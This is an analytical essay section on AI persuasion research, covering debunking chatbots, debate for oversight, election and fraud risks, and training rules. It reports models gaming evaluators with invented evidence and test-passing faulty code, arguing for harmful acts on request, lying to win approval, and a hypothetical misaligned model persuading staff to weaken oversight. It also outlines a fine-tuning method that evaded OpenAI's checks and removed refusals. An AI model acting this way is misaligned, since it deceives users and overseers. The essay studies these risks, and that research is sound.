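But facts alone may not be enough. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Among 1,514 American believers, a conversation with one of Google's Gemini models lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a control group, and was five to seven times as effective as a sheet of 15 facts with citations. The fact sheet was not tailored to each person's reasons, whereas even the single message in *Just the Facts* was. This differs from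 tailoring to demographics, which made so little difference to political persuasion.

The Gemini models also had fewer facts to work with so soon after the events. When little was known, they warned people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to examine their own evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a preprint on the Trump experiment, attributes the effect to both this encouragement of critical thinking and factual rebuttals. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the model were about half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about that attempt. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

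None of these experiments compared an ordinary model with one trained to persuade, so such training might still bring a further gain. The reward model in the *Levers* study added less than a point to commercial models' persuasive effect on political issues. For correcting false beliefs, a developer would probably do better to improve the model's knowledge and its ability to work out why someone holds a belief.

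### Health and charity

The method seems to work for health-related conspiracy beliefs too. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots can reduce these beliefs even though people perceive them as AI. This matters because people who hold such beliefs are more likely to refuse vaccines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

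The evidence on health behaviour is weaker. Akbulut and colleagues detected no effect on what people did about the supplements, and the physiotherapy study measured only how convincing the robot's messages seemed. A patient may have a good reason for not following advice. If she has stopped taking a medicine because it makes her dizzy, an assistant that finds this out can suggest that she ask her doctor about a different dose. A more persuasive assistant might only convince her to put up with the dizziness.

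Charity offers better evidence about behaviour, since Claude, given only instructions, raised more money than professional fundraisers in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiment. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) tested how far instructions could improve a model's appeals. They gave GPT-4o lists of persuasive strategies to choose from and had it ask 300 simulated donors for money. An appeal counted as a success if the donor expressed a clear intention to give within ten turns.

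| What the model received | All donors who agreed | Firm refusers who agreed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The task alone | 55.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten strategies from earlier research | 76.0% | 33.9% |
| 31 strategies, with descriptions | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The longest instructions raised the cost of a turn from about a tenth of a cent to half a cent, which is far cheaper than training a model. But GPT-4o also played the donors, and it seems unlikely that half of real people who had firmly decided not to give would agree after a short chat. Human raters preferred the version with 31 strategies to the one with ten, but they were reading the conversations and had no money at stake.

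Prompting doesn't necessarily produce more honest appeals than training. The 31 strategies include time pressure and scarcity, and a model can easily invent a deadline for an appeal that has none. A developer who wants honest fundraising has to control which tactics the model uses with either method.

### Two models in front of a judge

A model may eventually give answers that the people supervising it can't check, because the subject is too difficult or the evidence too long to read. Instructions may not solve this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A second model argues against the first, and a person decides which of them is right.

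Suppose the question is whether a shop's terms entitle a customer to a refund for her kettle. Both models have read the forty pages of terms, but the judge has not. The first model argues that she is entitled to a refund and quotes the clause on faulty goods. The second argues that she isn't and quotes a line excluding kettles in the "Classic" range. The first then quotes the product list, which puts her kettle in a different range. The judge decides that a refund is due, so the first model gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0.

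Training repeats this with thousands of questions, usually with copies of one model arguing both sides. The copies are equally skilled, so a judge's preference should depend more on which answer is true than on who argues better. The hope is that a false answer needs false or misleading support, which the opponent can expose. If so, practice at winning will help the side with the true answer more than its opponent.

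Khan and colleagues found early support for this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. When the judges were weaker language models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often.

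Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and choosing the most convincing. As with the reward model in the *Levers* study, this didn't change the debaters themselves. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael instead trained a small model to debate by having it practise against itself on similar reading questions, using a form of direct preference optimisation. A judge, also a language model, became about 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had this training.

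That is direct evidence that persuasion training can help someone find the truth, but the gain is small compared with what Khan and colleagues got from holding a debate at all. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without this training by having capable models argue opposing sides.

Skill at winning debates is also a poor measure of whether debate works as a safety method. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a team of GPT-4.1-mini agents with instructions for different parts of a debate and access to more than three million pieces of evidence. In simulated rounds against cases written by people, with Gemini as the judge, it won eight of ten when arguing for a proposal and nine of ten when arguing against one. Expert coaches also rated its arguments above human ones, though the test used only three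 arguments from each source. If a system can win from either side, its winning is little evidence of which side is right, so debate needs opponents of equal skill.

### What an opponent changes

Ordinary post-training resembles a debate with one side missing, because an evaluator decides whether to approve a model's answer without hearing a reply. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on reading questions and programming tasks, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. Training made the models better at convincing people, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming.

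The models learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, though Wen and colleagues had not set out to teach them this. Something similar happened in Wei and colleagues' courtroom, where the prosecutor also faced no opponent. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a single adviser to argue persuasively for one answer, but this brought no comparable improvement in the judge's accuracy.

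An opponent changes what the model has to gain from misleading the judge. Suppose a misleading claim raises a model's chance of winning by *g* if nobody exposes it, and lowers it by *l* if the opponent does. If the opponent exposes a share *e* of such claims, the claim pays when

(1 − *e*) × *g* > *e* × *l*

With no opponent, *e* is close to zero, so misleading the judge almost always helps the model. If *g* is 0.3 and *l* is 0.4, misleading the judge hurts the model once the opponent exposes more than 43% of misleading claims. A model in training would then do better by avoiding them.

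The opponent helps only if it can find the flaw and explain it to the judge, and there are several ways this can fail:

- **The flaw may be too hard to find.** Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest one knows something is wrong but can't say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers rules under which an honest debater needs about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof relies on assumptions about how stable the arguments are, which may not hold for real questions.
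- **Both models may share the mistake.** Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. If neither knows that the shop changed its terms last month, neither will tell the judge.
- **The judge may reward the wrong things.** If the judge is a language model that overrates signs of credibility, a true objection can lose to a false one that cites an impressive source.

Debate also seems to help most when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on several kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In all of them, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but results were mixed when the judges had the same information.

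*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) extends the favourable result to COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. People judging claims about it were about 10% more accurate overall after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, though the benefit was smaller for those sceptical of mainstream views. This supports giving people both sides, but doesn't show that the models presenting them need to be trained to win debates.

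Training debaters also carries its own risk, because in every debate with one right answer, one copy of the model practises defending a wrong one. The opponent may keep that copy from misleading the judge during training, but a user of the finished model has no opponent to help her. Chang and colleagues found that training on honest arguments alone made a model more willing to argue for conspiracy theories. A developer who trains debaters would be wise to keep them separate from the assistant it releases, and to test whether they behave differently when nobody is arguing against them.

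### Whether people agree to be persuaded

A person may not welcome a change in her beliefs, even if researchers do. Someone who asks a chatbot when the first moon landing took place hasn't asked it to argue her out of believing that NASA faked it. If the chatbot does so anyway, its developer has decided which of her beliefs need correcting. Some conspiracies are real, and a developer that wrongly dismisses one could mislead many people at once.

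A chatbot can state its aim and ask permission, and this seems to reduce its persuasive effect only slightly. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the true loss might be as large as 6 points. The participants in 2024 knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had described it as neutral.

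Disclosure weakens some kinds of persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to persuade people of the consensus view among economists when those people thought it was politically biased. If a model is biased, people ought to discount what it says. A developer who hides a bias to keep the model persuasive can no longer defend the persuasion by saying that users agreed to it.

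Asking permission may also limit how many people the chatbot reaches. The participants in these experiments were paid, and New Atlas reports that the researchers see getting people to talk to the chatbot willingly as a challenge. The believers who most need the evidence may be the most likely to decline. That is a real drawback of asking, but letting the chatbot argue with people who have told it not to is also a problem.

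A person can agree to a conversation and still be treated unfairly in it. The people in *Just the Facts* who credited facts and logic could at least say why they had changed their minds, which is half of Jones and Bergen's test. But people can be content with a conversation that misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models were allowed to lie, and they raised belief substantially as well as lowering it. People rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy.

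A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a model has treated her fairly. The same study found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. For factual beliefs, a developer can tell the model both to inform and to be accurate, so that a user who asks about the moon landing gets the relevant evidence and decides for herself. Fundraising is harder to handle this way, because no fact settles whether someone should give to a charity. A fundraiser at the door makes it obvious what he wants, but a chatbot that someone consults about her budget would have to tell her it was raising money before it asked for a donation.

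## How dangerous would a persuasion-trained model be in the world?

An ordinary model with suitable instructions can talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one, so harmful persuasion, like the good uses, may not need special training. The danger of persuasion training is the harm it adds beyond what an ordinary model can already do. That depends on who decides what the model argues for. It could be a campaign or a fraudster, a company selling through its own assistant, or the model itself, which might one day pursue aims that nobody gave it.

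### Changing votes with an ordinary model

The best evidence on campaigns comes from three national elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and the models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

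David Rand, a senior author, gave AFP the main results:

| Election | Largest reported shift on a 100-point scale | People who changed their voting intention |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States, 2024 | almost 4 points | about 1 in 25 |
| Canada and Poland, 2025 | up to 10 points | about 1 in 10 |

The American figure is for Trump supporters who talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris, and the others are for people who supported the opposing candidate. American voters had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, so a chatbot would have had less to tell them. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics also found that the conversations changed people's views.

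Rand puts the effect at three or four times that of a standard political advertisement, after conversations that averaged about six minutes (Marketplace, *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026). About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In the *Levers* study of British adults, about half remained after a month. Rand cautions that people stated how they intended to vote and may have voted differently.

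Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims. Rand thinks this is because right-leaning material on the internet tends to be less accurate, and the models reproduced that pattern from their training data. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models were told to be truthful. A campaign using such a model could therefore spread falsehoods without asking it to.

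Persuasion training would add little to such a campaign if the campaign can use a leading model, since the gain for commercial models in the *Levers* study was only 0.63 points. It would matter more to someone whose requests a leading model refuses.

### Whether a model follows harmful orders

*It's the Thought that Counts*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, measures how often models refuse to attempt persuasion. GPT-4o plays a user who rates a claim between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the model under test is told to convince the user over three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 claims range from the merits of cake over pie to recruitment for terrorism.

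Every model argued for the harmless claims, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. GPT-4o tried to argue for 59 of 100 claims in favour of plainly harmful acts, such as human trafficking and mass murder. When the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. *It's the Thought that Counts* treats this as a gap in its safeguards. GPT-4o had evidently learned to recognise requests for help with a crime, but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

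GPT-4o's measured rate of persuasion attempts on harmful claims ranged from 56% to 74% across five judges and two simulated users. Human reviewers agreed with the original judge on 77% of a sample of messages about harmful claims, excluding outright refusals. Nobody knows how many real people the messages would have convinced, because testing that would be unethical.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported results for newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for harmful acts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on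 it. The rate fell to about 25% when they let the model reason at length before replying.

So developers can nearly eliminate these attempts, but the improvement doesn't automatically carry over to the next model. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that attempts fell in new models from all three companies after its researchers told them about the problem, but then rose again in Google's. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control over AI.

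The tests also use openly harmful claims, but a fraudster doesn't have to reveal what a message is for. He could ask the model for a polite text from a shop's refund team, telling a customer that her kettle qualifies for a refund and asking her to confirm her card number. Real shops send similar messages, so a model that refuses to promote mass murder might still write this one.

Someone with technical skill can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, using a method that evades its checks on training data. Depending on the type of harm, the original model argued for 48% to 91% of the harmful claims, and the altered version argued for 93% to 100%. The fine-tuning trained GPT-4o to obey, and didn't have to make it any better at arguing.

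A fraudster may benefit more from a model's obedience than from its skill at persuasion. Suppose he uses it to text a million people, 2% reply, and one in 200 of those who reply loses $1,000. He takes $100,000 from 100 people, or 0.01% of those he texted. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a method too weak to swing an election can still be profitable for a criminal. If training made the model a third more convincing, he would have about 133 victims.

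### Selling through a trusted assistant

People already go to popular assistants for advice, so the companies that run them don't have to seek out an audience. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. But Rafael Batista, a researcher NPR interviewed, warns that a chatbot may select information that supports the way voters already lean, so they become more confident without learning much. He also points out that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models, which makes any bias hard to identify.

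The assistant may also have a lot of personal information about its user. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her exhaustion, her divorce and her debts. Her short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot can use what she has told it to choose the argument that would work on her. Nobody else sees the conversation, whereas other viewers can see a misleading television advertisement and complain about it.

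That example is invented, and the article's evidence is weaker than its argument. Its claim that personalised content is 65% more persuasive seems to be a misreading of the 64.4% figure from Salvi and colleagues' debates. But none of the experiments that found little benefit from tailoring gave a model access to months of private conversations or measured what people bought.

A company could instruct an ordinary assistant to favour certain products, but training would add more here than it adds to a campaign, because an assistant that handles purchases records what people buy after each conversation. The laboratory studies lacked such data. Hackenburg and colleagues had to pay people for the conversations that trained their reward model, whereas the company would get its records at no extra cost and on a far larger scale. It could reward the model for sales and let it learn what works, as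 Williams and colleagues' models learned which users would welcome harmful advice. Because the model would learn any manipulation from these rewards, an auditor would find no order to manipulate anyone in the assistant's instructions.

Outsiders can also influence what an assistant tells people. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots had almost no information about the election. He posted profiles of himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, for the chatbots to draw on. This helped voters, but a less scrupulous candidate could plant misleading material the same way. An assistant trained to be convincing would then present that material more convincingly, even if its developer favoured no candidate.

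### A model with aims of its own

Some AI safety researchers worry about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a model might need people to give it money, access or freedom from oversight, and it could use persuasion to get them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the model would have advantages no human persuader has. It could influence a decision-maker's allies and constituents as well as the decision-maker, and supply much of the information they all see. The essay also argues that the truth might not prevail, because people rarely change their minds when everyone they trust believes something else. A second AI that checks the first might not be in a position to notice its lies.

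This argument concerns models more powerful than any in the experiments, and there is little direct evidence for it. When Kowal and colleagues told 12 models to argue for weakening human control over AI, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused on any of the claims. But following an instruction is different from having a hidden goal. Chang and colleagues' persuasion-trained model is closer to an example of a hidden goal, because it argued against human control more often without being told to. However, it had also become more likely to argue for almost any position, and nothing suggests that it had a goal of reducing oversight.

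If a model did have such an aim, persuasion training could make it considerably more dangerous. The model would practice finding whatever argument moves a listener, and in Wei and colleagues' courtroom that practice included inventing evidence. Refusals would not help, because they stop a model from obeying harmful requests and here nobody has made one. The developer's own staff would also be consulting the more persuasive model every day. Of the three dangers, this one has the least evidence but probably the worst possible outcome.

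### Why so little has happened outside the laboratory

Three essays from the autumn of 2026 conclude that models mostly aren't changing opinions on a large scale, even if they can out-argue champion debaters. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that models are more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. He gives more weight to the models' limited impact on the world than to their laboratory scores. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that the laboratory results don't carry over to the world outside.

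His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 90% of it on behalf of Republicans, many of whom lost. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If there had been a late swing towards the party with the most AI advertising, polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead. Some campaigns had chatbots text voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

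Foreign propaganda has done no better, at least in the cases OpenAI has published. In the company's first report, none of the five operations that had used its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far a campaign has spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Attention explains much of this. People in an experiment have agreed to read what the chatbot writes, but someone who gets an unexpected text can delete it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The model writes its arguments almost for free, so most of that money presumably goes to finding people who will read them.

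Payment may also attract people who are easier to persuade. Tadepalli suggests that volunteers for these studies hold their beliefs less strongly than other people and trust the researchers' chatbot by default. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), a programmer in Dallas said all he remembered about one advertisement was thinking it was "so clearly fake". Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues' participants knew what the chatbot was trying to do and still changed their minds. Distrust may matter more when people are deciding whether to start a conversation.

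Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, unlike people in most of the experiments. If chatbots for both candidates reached the same voters, each might move people by several points in opposite directions, and the average could stay the same.

### How ten points shrink

A simple calculation shows how much these obstacles could matter. Suppose a state has a million voters, and a campaign uses a chatbot to text the half who lean towards its opponent. The inputs below are illustrative, although the reply rate is close to the 1.7% that one campaign reported.

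| Stage | Assumed share | Voters remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lean towards the opponent and get a text | 50% | 500,000 |
| Reply | 2% | 10,000 |
| Have a full conversation | 50% | 5,000 |

Assume that each full conversation moves a voter by 10 points, as in the strongest election results, and that a third of this remains on election day. Averaged over the whole electorate, the effect in points is

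10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.017

which is 600 times smaller than the laboratory effect. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a shift of 10 points went with about one voter in ten changing sides. If this fades at the same rate, one in 30 of the 5,000 votes differently, or about 167 people. Each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by about 333 votes.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, and its last row replaces the texting campaign with a slightly biased assistant.

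| Situation | Voters who change sides |
|---|---:|
| The campaign above | 167 |
| The same, with 0.63 points more from persuasion training | 177 |
| The same, with twice as many replies | 333 |
| An assistant that a fifth of the opponent's supporters consult, with an effect of 2 points | 667 |

Improving the model's arguments wins ten more voters, while doubling the number of replies wins 167 more. The assistant changes four times as many votes as the texting campaign because its users come to it, even though each conversation has a fifth of the effect. So the power to persuade someone who is already listening, which the laboratory studies measure, may be a small part of the danger.

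A campaign could also reward a model for getting replies and keeping people in the conversation. The reward models and courtroom games instead rewarded changing the beliefs of people who were already listening. Every text a campaign sends tests an opening line, and the results arrive within hours. The low reply rates of 2026 may not last, because they come from campaigns that were trying the method for almost the first time.

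### What the missing evidence can rule out

An effect that is hard to detect may exist even if nobody has observed it. In the example, the chatbot changes the margin by 0.03 percentage points. The polls in 2026 were wrong by about four points, over a hundred times as much, so even a careful analyst could not find the effect by comparing polls with results. The midterms are evidence against a large, one-sided effect, because a swing of several points towards the Republicans should have left some trace.

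They are a poor test of conversation in particular. The $187 million went on advertisements, many of them deliberately absurd, such as one that put several Democrats inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". An advertisement can't answer a voter's objections, and static messages were less persuasive than conversations in the *Levers* study. Republicans bought most of the advertisements, but they weren't the only party with chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democrat in West Virginia who used them. The failure of Republican advertisements is therefore weak evidence of how well chatbots worked.

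The published propaganda operations are also a biased sample, since they are the ones OpenAI caught. Operations that copy and paste the same slogans are presumably easier to catch than ones that hold convincing private conversations. Linch describes a case in which undisclosed AI persuasion apparently worked. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum ChangeMyView, and the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. In OpenAI's test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same forum, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. In the Zurich experiment, the accounts lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim and another claimed to be a trauma counsellor.

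Linch takes this as a sign that ethical experiments understate what models can do. That is a fair point, since scammers don't need an ethics board's approval. But people go to ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged, so the users in the experiment were already paying attention. The result fits the view that models persuade well only once people are willing to listen.

Tadepalli's conclusion therefore seems right for unsolicited political messages in 2026. He writes about political and social media persuasion, and his evidence is of little use for judging fraud, where a tiny success rate is enough, or assistants that people choose to consult. Conversations with those assistants are private, and election results or counts of suspicious accounts would not show what happened in them. The UK AI Security Institute also describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

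### Small models that anyone can train

A company can monitor a model on its own servers and suspend customers who use it for fraud, but it can't do either once people have downloaded an open model to their own computers. Persuasion training matters most for open models, because it raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9. In the texting example, such a model would win about 100 voters before training and 150 afterwards. A campaign or a fraudster might not notice the difference between 150 and the 167 that a model with the full 10-point effect would win.

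Open models will also often argue for conspiracy theories. In a partial reproduction of Kowal and colleagues' test, Begmuratov gave four open models 100 statements promoting such theories, and they argued for between 85% and 100% of the statements. He also found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek, a language with little training data. Speakers of such languages may therefore be less protected, although small models probably also write less persuasively in those languages.

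A leading developer that leaves persuasion out of its models' training does little to stop an outsider who can train an open model instead. The outsider still needs data on what changes people's minds and has to find an audience.

A developer that declines to train its models in persuasion does much more to prevent harm from its own products than from other people's models. A leading assistant, unlike an anonymous small model, has millions of users who confide in it and ask it how to vote. It can also more easily become the adviser that a government or an AI company relies on. Persuasion training would be most dangerous in a widely trusted assistant, and the company that trains the assistant decides whether to include it.

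## Could developers leave persuasion out of training?

A company can easily stop rewarding its assistant for changing minds, but other kinds of training can also make the assistant more persuasive, and that is harder to prevent. Leaving persuasion out of training reduces a model's persuasiveness only to the extent that it comes from practice at persuading people.

### Why persuasion is easier to train than accuracy

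A developer can find out whether an explanation convinced someone by asking her, but may need an expert to find out whether it was correct. For example, a customer can say whether she believes a shop owes her a refund, but a lawyer would have to read the shop's terms to say whether it does. Ratings from ordinary users are cheap and plentiful, so a developer that relies on them may mostly be training its model to convince people.

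Suppose raters can check a share *c* of a model's answers, and approve those that are correct. They approve the rest if they sound convincing. If the model is correct with probability *p* and convincing with probability *s*, its approval rate is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

If raters can check a fifth of the answers, making the model convincing ten percentage points more often raises approval by eight points, while making it correct ten points more often raises approval by two. The two improvements raise approval equally when raters can check half the answers.

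This suggests that developers should make correctness easier to reward by giving raters more time, better sources or expert help. Debate between models is another attempt to do this. The problem is probably worst in philosophy and ethics, where people can easily say whether an argument convinced them but disagree on what would make it correct.

A developer could also penalise convincing but wrong answers by asking the model questions with known answers and subtracting points whenever a rater approved a false answer. But the model might learn to be careful only on questions of that kind, and remain just as persuasive on questions whose answers nobody can check.

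### Would a model need practice on people?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people but get little practice at influencing them directly. Predicting how someone will react is different from choosing what to say to change that reaction, as the persuasion game and the simulated buildings showed. A developer could provide this practice by using other models as listeners, but they are poor substitutes for people. It could also pay people to listen, which costs more. If a model needs data from human listeners to become highly persuasive, a developer can keep it from becoming so by not collecting that data.

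But the cost is unlikely to deter a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. Conversations in the study averaged nine minutes, so these would have taken about 8,400 hours of people's time, or $127,000 at $15 an hour. Reinforcement learning would probably need more conversations, because the model has to try out new replies as it changes. Even a million conversations would cost about $2.25 million at the same rate, which a leading developer could afford but many of the outsiders who might train an open model could not.

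Companies that run popular chatbots also have records of conversations in which users asked about controversial subjects. Some of those users probably wrote that the chatbot had convinced them, and a company could train its model by rewarding the replies that came before those messages. The company already has these records, but they would be less reliable than an experiment, since many people change their minds without saying so and others agree out of politeness.

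A more serious objection is that, as far as outsiders can tell, leading models have become very persuasive without this kind of practice. They beat champion debaters largely by supplying more information faster. Practice would probably add more where success depends on finding out what someone hasn't said, which o3 did badly. Leaving it out may therefore do little to limit a model's skill at political argument, but more to limit its skill in private negotiations.

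### What ordinary training adds

Models can become more persuasive even if developers don't reward persuasion. Training on human approval had this effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and in OMAR, practice at pursuing social goals did too. Ordinary post-training may also explain why the newer GPT-4o was so much more persuasive than the older one. A company could therefore release a much more persuasive model and truthfully say it never trained for persuasion.

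Leaving persuasion out of training could still protect a model's honesty. A developer that doesn't reward a model for shifting beliefs or fine-tune it on persuasive arguments avoids the side effects that Wei et al. and Chang et al. found, even if the model becomes more persuasive for other reasons.

But leaving persuasion out of training doesn't avoid every risk. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, rewarding user approval taught an assistant to lie about bookings. A developer that stops rewarding a model for changing people's beliefs but still trains it on thumbs-up ratings may keep much of the dishonesty it wanted to prevent.

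### What a rule could forbid

The clearest rule would forbid developers from rewarding a model for shifting beliefs. An auditor with access to the training code could look for such a reward. The rule would cover the Old Bailey game and the reward model in the *Levers* study, but a company could get around it by rewarding sales or user ratings instead.

The rule could also forbid useful training. An AI tutor has to correct students' mistakes, so a developer might reasonably reward it when a student gives up a false belief. Abdulhai and colleagues' reward for honesty also depends on what the listener believes. A better rule would forbid rewards that increase whenever the listener moves towards the model's side, whether or not that side is right. The tutor's reward would be allowed, because it depends on the student moving towards the truth.

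The rule would have to cover decisions as well as beliefs to apply to sales and negotiations. A developer could then reward the refund assistant only for obtaining refunds that the shop owes. Debate training would need an exception, because a debater wins by convincing the judge even when it is defending the wrong answer. The rule could require developers to keep debaters separate from any model they release.

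A rule against persuasive training data would be harder to apply. Pre-training text is full of advertisements, speeches and arguments, and a model that had never seen any would be little use to someone writing a complaint. A developer could more easily exclude persuasive examples from fine-tuning. The evidence suggests this would affect a model's inclination to persuade more than its ability to do so. Fine-tuning on such examples made Chang and colleagues' model much more willing to argue, but barely increased persuasiveness in the *Levers* study.

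A rule could instead leave training alone and forbid certain uses, such as political campaigning. It would apply equally to models that became persuasive by accident. But a company could enforce it only if it could see what its customers were doing, and the rule would not cover an assistant that gives voters one-sided advice when they ask for help.

### What OpenAI tracks and what it promises

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of four main risks in its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion by April 2025, when the company stopped specifically evaluating it.

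OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The announcement doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. Measurement can't be the main obstacle, since researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. Severity may be, because the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A small change of opinion that fades within months does far less harm than that, but a model that persuaded its developer's staff to remove its safeguards might cause harm closer to that scale.

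OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level for a tracked risk, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Since the change, no level of persuasiveness triggers either requirement. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of risks needing more research. It relies instead on rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

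Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. Society has to deal with part of the problem, for example by teaching people to check what chatbots tell them. But outsiders can't see what a company rewards during training, so the company has to deal with that part itself.

Fortune also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters because a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model uses persuasion. Kowal and colleagues removed most of GPT-4o's refusals that way, so tests of the original model would not have shown how the altered one behaved.

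OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, still links to the 2025 announcement as the company's framework. OpenAI is now rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite gives the company an opportunity to reconsider persuasion.

OpenAI's main rules on manipulation are in its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 version, the company promises not to allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI released a new version in October 2026, organised around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found these basic promises unchanged.

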